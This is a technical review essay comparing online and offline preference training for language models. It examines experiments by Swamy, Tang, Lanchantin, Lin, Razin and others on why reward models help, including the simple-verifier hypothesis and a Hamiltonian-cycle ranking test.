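Offline pairs contain summaries from many other models, including some that the current policy would hardly ever write, while online pairs contain the policy's own summaries. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that outside answers can expose a model to behaviour it can't yet produce reliably, whereas training on its own answers allows it to be corrected on what it actually does.

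Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, make the most detailed case that the policy's own answers are what matters. They used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and had it relabel four public preference datasets. They trained one 770-million-parameter policy offline on the relabelled pairs and another online, with labels from a preference model of the same size trained on the same pairs. This preference model reads both answers together, so it isn't quite an explicit reward model. Both policies used the same loss, which is closely related to DPO's. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, with larger differences on summarisation and helpful conversation.

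Tang and colleagues then saved every pair from the online run, 32 pairs for each of 4,000 steps. Offline training on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, because the same model makes the same updates. But when they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared on three of the four datasets. The prompts, answers and labels were the same, but the policy now often trained on answers it was not yet, or no longer, likely to write. A small amount of shuffling did no harm.

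Tang and colleagues generated a dataset with the fully trained online policy and had the 11B model label it. The policy wrote much better answers than the starting model, but offline training on this dataset barely improved the starting model. Datasets in which at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model worked better.

Swamy and colleagues doubt this explanation because, by the data processing inequality, the policy's own answers add no information about human preferences. This is correct, but it applies to what an ideal learner could do with the data. The shuffling experiment shows that a real training algorithm can do well or badly with the same information. Swamy and colleagues have no experiment of their own against this explanation.

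Their results show that a policy can benefit without constantly fresh samples, since their online stage used a single batch. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that answers close to the starting model are the most useful. How much the order of the data matters also depends on the loss. When Tang and colleagues trained only on the winning answer of each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training.

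Evidence from a larger model suggests that fresh samples provide a separate benefit. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the latest version of the model replaced the one generating the answers. For mathematics, a program checked final answers against an answer key. For chat, an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked the answers, and GPT-4o judged the trained models on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

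| Source of the training answers | Mathematics accuracy | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4% | 21.3% |
| Starting model only | 53.7% | 38.3% |
| Policy refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 59.4% |
| Policy refreshed at every update | 58.7% | 60.1% |

Lanchantin and colleagues call the second row offline training, but Swamy and colleagues would call it online, because a verifier ranks samples from the policy that is about to train on them. The table therefore doesn't replicate the summarisation experiment, but it does isolate the effect of refreshing the samples. The last three rows use the same verifier, so its simplicity can't explain why refreshed samples did so much better. Refreshing every 10 updates worked nearly as well as refreshing at every update. Answers to chat prompts grew longer during online training because the reward model favoured length, but the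 win rate is corrected for length.

Tang and colleagues come closer to a replication at larger sizes, with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters. Online training kept its advantage, though it shrank slowly as the policies grew. The preference model stayed the same size throughout, so the 11B policy learned from a much smaller verifier.

*LIONs* (2024) trained a policy offline on 10,000 pairs, then gave it one more round of DPO on 10,000 pairs of its own answers. The policy then performed about as well as one trained offline on 100,000 pairs. But Pair-RM, a ready-made model with its own training data, ranked the answers and may have supplied information that the original 10,000 pairs lacked.

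Online training can do worse than offline training. *CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference training across languages, used the same outside reward model to label a fixed set of answers and to label new ones during training. The offline run improved its score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept the improvement, while the online run never moved more than 0.2 from its starting point. The paper attributes the difference to the online policy continually adapting to the reward model's biases, which it couldn't do with a fixed set of labels. The effects are small and the paper doesn't test this explanation separately, but it is plausible that fresh samples help only while the verifier can still judge them.

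### Staying close to the reference policy

The usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy is the KL divergence, an average over the answers that the new policy writes:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{\text{new}}}\bigl[\log P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

Offline DPO uses the two probabilities only for answers in the dataset and never samples from the new policy, so it can't measure this average. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that offline methods therefore need a dataset with much broader coverage than online methods do.

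Suppose the reference policy writes answers A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the dataset's only preference label ranks A above B. Training might change the probabilities to 25%, 5% and 70%. The DPO loss improves because A's probability has halved while B's has fallen to an eighth of its original value. But the policy now mostly writes C, which nobody has judged. Sampling a few answers would reveal the problem.

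Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the winning answers in the dataset fell during training, and fell most in offline runs. The probability of the losing answers must have fallen even more, since the offline policies got better at telling winners from losers. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and offline training doesn't directly control which ones.

Song and colleagues propose a hybrid method that keeps the offline comparisons but samples from the policy to compute the KL penalty. The new samples need no labels. If poor regularisation were the whole problem, this method should make offline training perform as well as online training. According to Swamy and colleagues, it reduces the difference but does not eliminate it. This is their best evidence on the point, and they are unlikely to be biased against the coverage explanation, since three of them co-wrote the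 paper that proposed that explanation.

They add that some methods without an explicit penalty do well, and that online training also does better on tasks where staying close to the reference matters little. Their last argument is weaker. They point out that the offline and online runs in the summarisation experiment differed even though both used the same regulariser. But that is consistent with the coverage argument, in which the same formula restrains a policy better when the pairs contain the policy's own answers.

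The reference policies also differed. Each online run used the policy that had generated its samples as the reference, so an online round after an offline pass could start from the offline policy and move further away without a penalty for the distance already covered. The check without GPT-4o is somewhat reassuring because it did penalise distance. Overall, poor regularisation is unlikely to be the only cause but is likely to have contributed, and Swamy and colleagues take the same view.

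### An easier optimisation problem

Both kinds of training may be able to reach the same good policy, but offline training may get stuck on the way. Swamy and colleagues attribute a version of this idea to Xu and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that offline methods have to escape extra local minima, which are solutions that no small change can improve even though better ones exist. Xu and colleagues compared DPO with a different algorithm, PPO, but both runs in the summarisation experiment used the DPO loss and the same number of steps, so a difference between algorithms can't explain the result.

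Swamy and colleagues then consider whether the reward model's labels on new summaries, which add no information, might still make a good policy easier to find, as the extra digits do in the Sudoku example. If so, adding more of these labels should help further.

To test this, they had the policy summarise additional posts from the dataset used to train the starting model, and had the reward model rank those summaries too. This nearly tripled the data for the online round. The win rate rose from 56.1% to 56.6% for the 1.4B model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the 2.8B model, with both differences well within the margin of error.

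The result rules out a simple shortage of online pairs. It is weaker evidence on whether redundant labels help at all, because the original online round may already have contained as many of them as the policy could use. Removing labels would have tested this better than adding them. The starting model had also trained on human-written summaries of the additional posts, which might have made its own summaries of those posts less informative.

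The additional posts came from the same forum and were used for the same kind of summary, so the experiment added prompts without making them more varied. News articles or technical documents might have exposed weaknesses that another 100 Reddit posts about relationships would not.

Swamy and colleagues find it unclear how the same number of online samples could make the same loss easier to optimise. In Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment, however, the same loss and the same pairs produced better or worse policies depending on the order of the pairs. Optimisation clearly can matter, even if a lack of redundant data isn't the reason.

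### Broader data for the reward model

The best public reward models have usually trained on more varied data than the policies they are compared with. Reward models might be better at using varied data, as in the maze example, where a verifier can learn from paths by all kinds of walkers. The human comparisons in the summarisation dataset are similarly varied because the summaries came from many policies.

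If reward models benefit more from variety, removing it should shrink the advantage of online training. Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset in which the starting model wrote both summaries of every post and GPT-4o chose the winner. They then repeated the experiment with the 1.4B model.

| Training | Human comparisons, varied summaries | GPT-4o labels, one policy's summaries |
|---|---|---|
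| One offline pass | 49.7% | 56.8% |
| One online round | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| One offline pass, then one online round | 59.3% | 65.2% |

An online round after the offline pass still added 8.4 points, compared with 9.6 in the original experiment. So the reward model doesn't need summaries from many sources to improve an offline policy. Swamy and colleagues take this as evidence against the explanation based on data variety, though they accept that more varied data would probably produce a better reward model.

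The second row is less clear-cut. Starting from the same model, an online round beat an offline pass by 6.4 points with the varied data but by only 2.0 points with the narrow data. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because both methods now train on summaries by the starting model, and the online round only replaces GPT-4o's labels with the reward model's. That is reasonable, but the result also supports the view that training on the policy's own answers matters, because most of the offline method's disadvantage in this comparison disappeared once it had such answers too.

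The narrow dataset changed both the source of the summaries and the source of the labels. GPT-4o produced the labels and judged the final results using the same instructions. The higher win rates in the right-hand column may therefore come from training on the policy's own summaries, from learning GPT-4o's preferences, or from both. There was also no run with two offline passes on the narrow data, so some of the 8.4 points may come from extra training steps. In the original experiment, a second offline pass added 2.5 points.

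GPT-4o labelled every pair in the narrow dataset using the same procedure. Swamy and colleagues didn't flip a share of the labels, mix labellers who disagree, or change how often a good summary appeared in a pair. The experiment therefore would not have shown, for example, whether a reward model is better than a policy at averaging out contradictory labels.

The simple-verifier hypothesis correctly predicts that online training keeps an advantage when the prompts or the data change, since neither change makes summaries easier to write or harder to judge. The explanation based on the policy's own answers also predicts this, because every online run included those answers. The two explanations make different predictions only when the task changes, as when Swamy and colleagues asked for two-word summaries.

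### Ranking unfamiliar answers

An online policy writes answers that aren't in the human comparisons, and the reward model has to rank them. If explicit reward models rank these answers better than the implicit ones inside DPO policies do, training on their rankings could improve those policies. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that online sampling helps most when the reference policy rarely writes the best answers. When it already writes them often, offline training can be enough. Swamy and colleagues point out that this explanation implicitly assumes the reward model can recognise good answers far from its training data.

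Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models built from Gemma and Mistral models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets, then measured how often it ranked new pairs as the labellers had. On new pairs from the training dataset, the explicit models were more accurate than the implicit ones in 52% of comparisons, which is about chance. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit models were more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit models' accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

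Changing datasets changes both the prompts and the answers, so Lin and colleagues also varied them separately. To vary the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To vary the answers, they trained on one set and tested on new answers by Llama-3 models to the same kind of prompt. The implicit model did worse in both tests. The first test covers the change of prompt that the summarisation experiment left out, but it measures ranking accuracy, not the quality of a trained policy.

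Swamy and colleagues noticed that such comparisons change two things at once, because a DPO score both sums token log-probabilities and subtracts the reference policy's log-probability. To separate the two, they trained a third kind of reward model, an implicit one without a reference, which scores an answer by its log-probability times a constant. They then measured how much probability each kind of model assigned to human choices on held-out comparisons, where guessing would give 0.5.

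| Reward model | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Implicit, without a reference | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Explicit | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The explicit model did best at both sizes, even though the held-out comparisons came from the same dataset as the training data. But dropping the reference accounts for most of the difference between DPO and the explicit model (0.041 of 0.067 at the smaller size and 0.053 of 0.065 at the larger). The remaining advantage of scoring the whole answer is fairly small by this measure.

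These numbers depend on how far apart a model's two scores are as well as on which answer it scores higher, so they are also not accuracies, although Swamy and colleagues sometimes call them that. A model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly gives the human choice an average probability of 0.52 if its two scores always differ by 0.2 points, and 0.59 if they always differ by 1 point. Each implicit score is multiplied by a small constant, 0.05 for DPO and 1/53 for the version without a reference, so the implicit models may look worse than their rankings are.

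Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Swamy and colleagues used each kind of reward model to choose among up to 25 summaries, generated by either the starting model or the offline DPO policy, at both model sizes. With enough candidates, the explicit model chose the best summaries in all four settings, followed by the implicit model without a reference and then DPO. This matches the order in the table, although two rankings of only three items could easily match by chance.

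The explicit model still does better when the reference policy is removed, so the reference policy can't be the full explanation. Differences in training could still contribute. The explicit model was trained with a higher learning rate and half the batch size of the implicit models, so it received twice as many updates from the same data. Swamy and colleagues chose DPO's low learning rate because it produced better policies, but the best rate for writing summaries may not be the best for ranking them.

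Swamy and colleagues reject the other four alternatives but consider this one only incomplete. Even if explicit reward models rank unfamiliar answers better because they already rank familiar ones better, that doesn't explain why they do better on familiar answers, since explicit and implicit reward models started from the same model and were trained on the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the implicit model has the harder function to learn. Other researchers attribute the difference to the implicit model's sensitivity to exact wording.

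Better ranking may not be enough to explain better writing either. Tang and colleagues found that their preference models ranked answers more accurately than policies of the same size did, as this explanation requires. But among the policies, accuracy at ranking the dataset's pairs was only weakly related to the quality of their answers. Online policies wrote better answers than offline policies, even though they ranked slightly under half of the pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for offline policies.

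### Reranking by the policy's own score

In the best-of-N experiment, DPO's implicit score was the worst of the three, but using it to choose among several summaries from the offline DPO policy still raised the win rate. The score came from the same training run as the policy, so some of the gain from reranking is available without a separate model that specialises in judging.

The implicit score is high for answers that training has made much more likely. Choosing the highest-scoring of 25 answers therefore shifts the output further in the direction training had already moved it, somewhat like training with a weaker penalty for leaving the reference policy. This extra shift helps if training stopped short of the best point.

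Tang and colleagues found, in apparent contradiction, that their policies could not rank pairs of their own answers significantly better than chance, whether trained online or offline. The models, losses and judges differed between the studies, so both findings may be right. A very weak signal can also be hard to detect when comparing pairs but still useful for selection. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.1 between score and quality, the better answer of a pair gets the higher score only 53% of the time, but choosing the highest-scoring of 25 answers raises average quality by about 0.2 standard deviations.

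The policy's own score has some value, so the natural control for a separate reward model is online training in which the policy labels its own answers. Lin and colleagues made this comparison with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Offline DPO raised its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval from 5.9% to 10.1%. Two rounds of online training then raised it to 11.1% with labels from the policy's implicit score, and to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model trained on the same original comparisons.

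By these figures, self-labelling produced a little over a quarter of the gain that the explicit model did. The exact share is uncertain, because a 1-point gain is about the size of the standard errors that Lanchantin and colleagues report on the same benchmark. But both arms of the comparison trained on fresh samples from their own policy, so most of the improvement depended on which model ranked the samples.

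## Experiments that try to remove the gap

If reward models help because judging an answer is easier to learn than writing one, they should stop helping on tasks where judging is just as hard. The experiments with extra prompts and narrower data couldn't test this because they didn't change the task, so Swamy and colleagues designed two tasks on which, they argue, the difficulty gap nearly disappears. The first asks for two-word summaries, which makes the policy simpler, and the second scores summaries with a rule that makes the reward more complicated.

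Both tests used the 1.4B Pythia model and the usual offline DPO pass followed by an online round. The table compares the results with those for ordinary summaries.

| Task and measure | Starting model | One offline pass | Offline pass, then online round | Two offline passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, win rate | 26.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% | 52.2% |
| Two-word summaries, win rate | 6.3% | 21.9% | 23.2% | – |
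| Ordinary length, ROUGE-L score | – | 0.354 | 0.352 | 0.358 |

The online round added 9.6 points on ordinary summaries but only 1.3 on two-word summaries, and it slightly lowered the ROUGE-L score. The simple-verifier hypothesis predicts both results.

### Making the policy simpler

The idea behind the two-word test is easiest to see with single-token answers. The soft-optimal policy turns rewards of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and taking logarithms recovers the rewards, up to an additive constant. The policy has no later tokens to plan for, so a network that has learned the rewards has in effect learned the policy too, and learning either one should take the same amount of data.

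Two-word summaries come close to this case. Swamy and colleagues limited them to five tokens, compared with 53 for ordinary summaries. The limit was more than two because one word can take several tokens. Nobody had collected human preferences between two-word summaries, so they had GPT-4o write two for each training post and pick the better one. GPT-4o also wrote the reference summaries for 6,000 test posts and judged the results.

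With that many test posts, each win rate has a standard error of about half a point. The 1.3-point gain may be real, but it is much smaller than the gain on ordinary summaries. The low starting level doesn't explain the difference. On ordinary summaries, the online round raised the odds of winning by nearly half, and the same increase here would have taken the win rate from 21.9% to about 29%. The policy also had much room to improve, since it still lost more than three quarters of its comparisons with GPT-4o.

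A five-token answer can still require the policy to plan ahead, as the two-token answers "red car" and "blue bus" did in the earlier example. The hypothesis therefore predicts a much smaller advantage for online training on this task, but not necessarily none. A gain of about one point fits that prediction well.

### Making the reward more complicated

ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both, allowing other words in between, and adjusts for the lengths of the texts. The version in this experiment is

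$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \times \text{length of shared sequence}}{\text{length of summary} + \text{length of reference}}$$

Suppose the reference is "My roommate never pays rent on time". The summary "My roommate is late with rent" shares the words "my", "roommate" and "rent" with it, in the same order, so it scores 2 × 3/(6 + 7), or 0.46. "Roommate keeps paying late" means nearly the same thing but shares only one word, so it scores 0.18.

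In the experiment, neither the policy nor the reward model had access to the reference, which was the preferred summary of the post in the human comparison data. Swamy and colleagues argue that even the simplest exact verifier would therefore need a table listing the reference for every post. A policy with that table could write a perfect summary by copying the entry, so writing and judging would be about equally complicated.

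This argument applies to posts whose references are in the table. The test used other posts, and a reward model can't learn the exact wording of a reference that isn't in its training data. It can only estimate how much a summary would overlap with a typical reference. It could do this by generating several likely references and averaging the overlap, but such a verifier would be at least as complicated as a generator. However, a few simple features, such as a summary's length and its use of the post's main nouns, might predict much of the score. If so, a fairly simple verifier would still be useful, and the test may not have removed the gap.

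The test also doesn't show how much improvement was possible. A second offline pass raised the score by only 0.004, and without a score for the starting model, we can't tell how much the first pass helped.

### Too little variety among short answers

Online training, like reranking, needs candidates that differ in quality. Two-word summaries may not differ enough. For example, a judge has little reason to prefer "roommate trouble" to "roommate problems", or the reverse.

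The sampling method makes this problem worse. Swamy and colleagues drew the online round's 25 candidates per post at a temperature of 0.1, which raises each token's probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to add up to one. At this temperature, a policy that gives three tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at every step would pick the first token 99.4% of the time. All 25 candidates would then be identical for about 46% of posts if summaries had five tokens, but for only about 0.03% if they had 53.

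If all the candidates for a post are identical, that post provides no training signal in the online round, because the preferred and rejected answers always get the same score. These percentages are only illustrative, since real policies are more certain at some steps than at others. Still, the same low temperature could leave enough variety in ordinary summaries and too little in two-word ones. The paper doesn't report how many of the two-word candidates were distinct.

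The training data may also have made the reward model less useful. It was trained on pairs of summaries by GPT-4o, then used to rank summaries by a small Pythia model. GPT-4o's two-word summaries of the same post may often have been about equally good, so some labels were probably close to arbitrary. Pythia's mistakes, such as a phrase cut off at the token limit, may rarely have appeared in the training pairs.

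The design should have favoured online training in one respect, though, because the online pairs came from the policy itself while the offline pairs came from another model. If training on the policy's own answers were enough to produce a large gain, this test should have shown one. The result therefore also counts against that explanation, unless the candidates were too similar for any method to learn much from them.

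### A reward model that may not have worked

Swamy and colleagues report how well their reward models fit held-out comparisons of ordinary summaries, but not how well they fit in the ROUGE-L test or the two-word test. This matters because a reward model that can't predict ROUGE-L would give the online round nearly random labels, and training on random labels doesn't help under any of the competing explanations.

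The simple-verifier hypothesis predicts that a complicated reward will be hard to learn, so low accuracy alone wouldn't contradict it. But the hypothesis is about how hard judging is relative to writing, and the ROUGE-L test probably made judging harder in absolute terms. If writing well became harder by even more, the gap would remain, and online training could still fail because the labels were poor. Comparing the explicit reward model with DPO's implicit one on the same ROUGE-L pairs would help to show whether the gap remains. If the hypothesis is right and the gap is gone, the explicit model should have lost its advantage.

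The offline policy also had unusually good training data in this test. For each post, Swamy and colleagues sampled 25 summaries from the starting model, scored them by true ROUGE-L, and used the best and worst as the training pair. The online round built its pairs the same way, but with the reward model's predicted scores instead of the true ones.

The formula for best-of-N gains shows how much this could matter. If qualities and scores are normally distributed, the average difference in true quality between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of N candidates is

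$$\text{average difference within a pair} = 2 \times \rho \times s \times M_N$$

where ρ is again the correlation between score and quality, s is the spread in quality, and M_N is about 1.97 for N = 25. True scores have ρ = 1, so the offline pairs in the ROUGE-L test would differ by about 3.9 s. A reward model with ρ = 0.5 would produce online pairs that differ by only half as much.

In the experiment with GPT-4o's labels, where an online round after the offline pass added 8.4 points, the online pairs would instead have had the larger difference in quality. Each offline pair consisted of two ordinary samples, which differ by about 1.1 s on average, while online pairs chosen with ρ = 0.5 would differ by about 2 s. If pairs with a larger difference in quality make better training data, this could explain why online training helped with GPT-4o's labels but not with ROUGE-L, regardless of any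 change in the difficulty gap. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The researchers could settle much of the uncertainty with a simple control, an online round that uses accurate labels. They could rank the offline policy's new summaries by true ROUGE-L score in the ROUGE-L test and have GPT-4o rank them in the two-word test. If this round produced a large gain, the learned reward model must have limited the original results. If it produced almost no gain, the tasks left little for online training to improve, and the original results would be weak evidence about why reward models help elsewhere.

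### Small reward models do as well as large ones

The hypothesis also depends on a gap existing for ordinary summaries. To test for one, Swamy and colleagues trained explicit reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and used each for best-of-N reranking of up to 25 candidates. The candidates came from a 1.4B policy and a 6.9B policy, neither of which had yet been trained on preferences.

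The three reward models gave nearly identical results. For the 6.9B policy, the smallest worked about as well as a reward model of the policy's own size, and the largest brought no clear improvement for the 1.4B policy. But the larger policy wrote better summaries than the smaller one. Swamy and colleagues conclude that judging summaries needs a smaller network than writing them, so the verifier is the simpler function.

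That is a reasonable reading, but limited data could produce the same pattern. All three reward models learned from the same roughly 93,000 comparisons, and people often disagree about which of two summaries is better. Once a small network has learned everything that can be learned from such labels, a larger one can't do better. More comparisons or cleaner labels might let the larger reward models outperform the smaller ones.

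By the best-of-N formula, a verifier whose scores correlate 10% more strongly with quality produces a 10% larger gain. If reranking with the original verifier adds 10 points to the win rate, reranking with the better one would add 11. That 1-point difference would be hard to detect with 600 test posts, although using the same posts for every reward model makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

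Another problem with the comparison is that the policies in this test had learned only from pre-training and from imitating human-written summaries, whereas the reward models had also trained on preferences. The main experiment allows a closer comparison because it shows how much policies of different sizes gained from the same preference data. One offline pass raised the win rate by 23.5 points for the 1.4B policy and by 24.4 points for the 2.8B policy.

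Doubling the policy's size barely changed how much it improved from training on preferences. The comparison covers only two sizes, but it suggests that learning from this dataset depends little on network size, for both reward models and policies. The larger policy's advantage came mostly from earlier training.

Parameter count is also a rough guide to simplicity, which the hypothesis defines as the number of layers a circuit needs. A network can have more parameters because it has wider layers rather than more layers. Even if a small network can represent a good verifier, it might need as many comparisons to learn one as a policy needs to learn to write. The hypothesis depends on the amount of data, which this experiment kept fixed.

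### Training on less data

An experiment in the first version of the paper varied the amount of data by using smaller and smaller fractions of the human comparisons. The online round's advantage stayed roughly constant, although the hypothesis predicts that it will disappear with unlimited data. The researchers read this as a sign that the dataset is far too small for the advantage to disappear. They also suggest that more data may lead to more complicated reward models, each still simpler than its optimal policy.

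Both suggestions are possible, but they make the hypothesis hard to test this way, because it would fit either a shrinking advantage or a constant one. A constant advantage can mean that the limit where it disappears is still far away. The simplest mathematical version of the hypothesis does predict that the advantage shrinks. In the sparse-reward example by Shi and colleagues, the errors of both methods fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, so the difference between them should halve each time the data doubles. Win rates don't translate directly into these errors, but a constant difference doesn't particularly support this version. It would also be expected if online training helped for a reason unrelated to the amount of preference data, such as using the policy's own answers.

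Sampling error could account for some of the difference between the 10 to 12 points in this experiment and the 6.4 points that Swamy and colleagues later reported for the full dataset. The later version of the paper omits the experiment and doesn't explain the change.

### How much a failed refutation counts for

Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others, and they accept that the others are hard to rule out completely. They call this part of the paper "Failing to falsify" the hypothesis, and cite the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories can survive attempts to refute them but can never be proved. In the abstract of the published version, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, they write more positively that this explanation has "the most support".

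The tests deserve some credit because they could have contradicted the hypothesis. A 10-point gain on two-word summaries, for example, would have been a serious problem for it. Low variety is mainly a concern for two-word summaries, and the unusually strong offline data is a concern only for ROUGE-L, so a critic who rejects the difficulty gap may need a different explanation for each result.

How strongly the results support the hypothesis depends on how likely they would be if it were false. Suppose the hypothesis made these results 90% likely and the alternatives together made them 60% likely. The results should then raise the odds of the hypothesis from even to 3 to 2. If the alternatives made the results only 10% likely, the odds should rise to 9 to 1. The tests are closer to the first case because the possible problems with variety and reward-model accuracy could each remove the benefit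 of online training, even if the difficulty gap did not cause that benefit.

### A stronger test

A better experiment would vary the length of the summaries while keeping the candidates equally varied and the reward model equally accurate. It could use the same posts throughout, with word limits such as 2, 5, 10, 25 and 50. If online training gains more from longer summaries under these conditions, the difficulty of learning to write them becomes a much more likely cause.

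Removing the gap requires a way to know the true quality of any summary. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, for example, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained a "golden" reward model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and used it in place of human judges on a public dataset of conversations. The golden model labelled the training pairs and evaluated the final policies, so the researchers could also check other reward models against it.

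Zhang and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models based on Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They used the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size throughout, which removes a difference in settings that complicates the summarisation results. The explicit models ranked newly generated answers more accurately, and their estimated preference probabilities were closer to the true ones. Three rounds of online training also beat offline DPO at both sizes. However, the "true" preferences came from a reward model, which may have favoured the explicit models because they compute their scores in a similar way.

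With a golden reward model, the researchers could measure how much the quality of the candidates varies at each length. They could then raise the sampling temperature for short summaries, or select sets of candidates, until the variation was the same at every length. They would also need to discard duplicates, since 25 candidates that include only two distinct summaries are not equivalent to 25 different ones.

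Matching the reward models' accuracy across lengths is harder, because each reward model has to learn from the same comparisons as the policy. One solution is to train a reward model at each length, measure how well it ranks the policy's own candidates, and find the length where it does worst. Adding random noise to the scores at the other lengths would lower their accuracy to that level. The labels used in the online rounds would then be equally informative at every length.

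At every length, the offline pairs should come from the starting model, and the two answers in each pair should differ in quality by about as much as those in the online pairs. Otherwise, an online advantage that grows with length could mean only that outside answers become less suitable for training as they get longer. Every condition should also include a second offline pass, which the two-word test lacks, so that an online round's advantage can't come from extra training alone.

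If the advantage of online training still grew with length, that would be good evidence for the simple-verifier hypothesis. If it stayed the same, the weak result on two-word summaries probably came from a lack of variety or poor labels.

Adding an offline method from Zhang and colleagues at each length could separate the benefit of the reward model's judgments from the benefit of new answers. The method keeps the original pairs but replaces part of each win-or-lose label with the explicit reward model's estimate of how likely that win was. In their tests, it performed about as well as repeated online training and took about 42% less training time.

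A task on which the gap is certain to be large would also help. Razin and colleagues used Hamiltonian cycles, the round-trip routes that are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. An implicit reward model couldn't generate a single valid route, but it ranked valid and invalid routes on new networks with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for an explicit model. The experiment didn't include online training, so it doesn't show which method would produce the better policy. But it measured judging and generating separately, and having to serve as a generator did not make the implicit model less accurate at judging routes.

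## The rival explanation: reliance on surface wording

The test with Hamiltonian cycles is part of a broader argument by Razin and colleagues. They accept that explicit reward models usually rank answers better than implicit ones. They think this is because an implicit reward model's scores depend too heavily on the exact words of the answers it trained on, not because generation is difficult.

They reject an intuitive argument about answers that are harder to write than to recognise. An implicit reward model is also a policy, so it seems to need the ability to write correct answers in order to recognise them, while an explicit reward model only needs to recognise them. Swamy and colleagues make a version of this argument when they compare an implicit reward model to a Q-function.

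Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may help explain why policies trained with a separate reward model produce better text than DPO policies, but they deny that it explains why explicit reward models are better at ranking.

### Ranking answers without being able to write them

Razin and colleagues call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every right answer to a prompt at least δ points above every wrong one. Their first theorem is that an implicit reward model can meet this standard even if training has increased the policy's chance of writing a right answer by no more than a fixed factor:

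$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{right answer}) \leq e^{\delta/\beta} \times P_{\text{old}}(\text{right answer})$$

The proof constructs such a policy by taking the reference policy, multiplying the probability of every right answer by exp(δ/β), and then dividing all the probabilities by a constant so that they add up to one. The implicit score is β times the change in log-probability, so every right answer scores exactly δ more than every wrong one.

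Suppose the reference policy writes a right answer once in 10,000 attempts, β is 0.1 and δ is 0.2. The factor is e², or about 7.4, so the new policy is right about 7 times in 10,000. It ranks every pair of right and wrong answers correctly, but getting one right answer by sampling from it would take about 1,350 attempts on average.

A fixed factor matters even less on problems that get harder as they grow. If the chance of a right answer halves with each point added to a network, it is about 1 in 10¹⁵ for 50 points, and multiplying it by 7.4 makes no practical difference. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that if the reference policy's chance of success falls faster than any inverse polynomial in prompt length, an implicit reward model built on it can be a perfect verifier while its own chance of generating a right answer falls that fast too.

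The size of the margin matters, though. With δ = 1 in the same example, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the policy is right 69% of the time. This is the lowest accuracy possible with that margin, because the probability of each right answer must have grown at least 22,000 times as much as that of each wrong one. An implicit model that separates all right answers from all wrong ones by a wide margin may therefore have to become a good generator. Correct ranking needs only a tiny margin, but the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the margin widens, so training pushes towards wide margins.

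### The Hamiltonian-cycle test

The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that training will find it. To test whether training does, Razin and colleagues generated 1,000 training networks and 200 test networks, each with 10 points. They laid down one cycle through all the points, so every network had a solution, then added each of the other possible links with a probability of 20%. Each comparison paired an ordering of the points that forms a valid cycle with one that doesn't.

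Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from Pythia-1B. Both kinds ranked every training pair correctly. On the test networks, the implicit models ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit models 98.0%, averaged over three runs. That gap is two or three pairs out of 200, too small to show that implicit models are better at this, but they clearly weren't worse. The researchers then sampled one route from the implicit model for each training and test network, and none was valid. Changing the number of points, the density of links, the learning rate or β gave similar results.

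The model found no cycle in 1,200 sampled routes. It may still be able to find one, but that result would be very unlikely if its success rate were above 0.3%, so it ranks routes far better than it writes them.

A policy could do this by leaving the probabilities of the first nine points as they were and lowering that of the tenth if the route has used a missing link. With β = 0.01, the value in the experiment, cutting the probability of the last point from 50% to 0.5% lowers the score by about 0.05. That is enough to rank the route below a valid one with an otherwise similar score, but it doesn't help the policy choose the first nine points. The trained models may have worked differently, but this example shows why a model can score a finished route without planning one.

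The test may have been fairly easy. A random ordering of the ten points uses about six links that aren't in the network, so if the wrong routes were random orderings, a rough count of missing links would rank most pairs correctly. Wrong routes with only one missing link would be harder to detect. The accuracy figures also cover only orderings of the ten points, but a policy can write other things, such as a list that repeats a point. So good ranking on the test pairs doesn't guarantee that the implicit model could rerank its own output.

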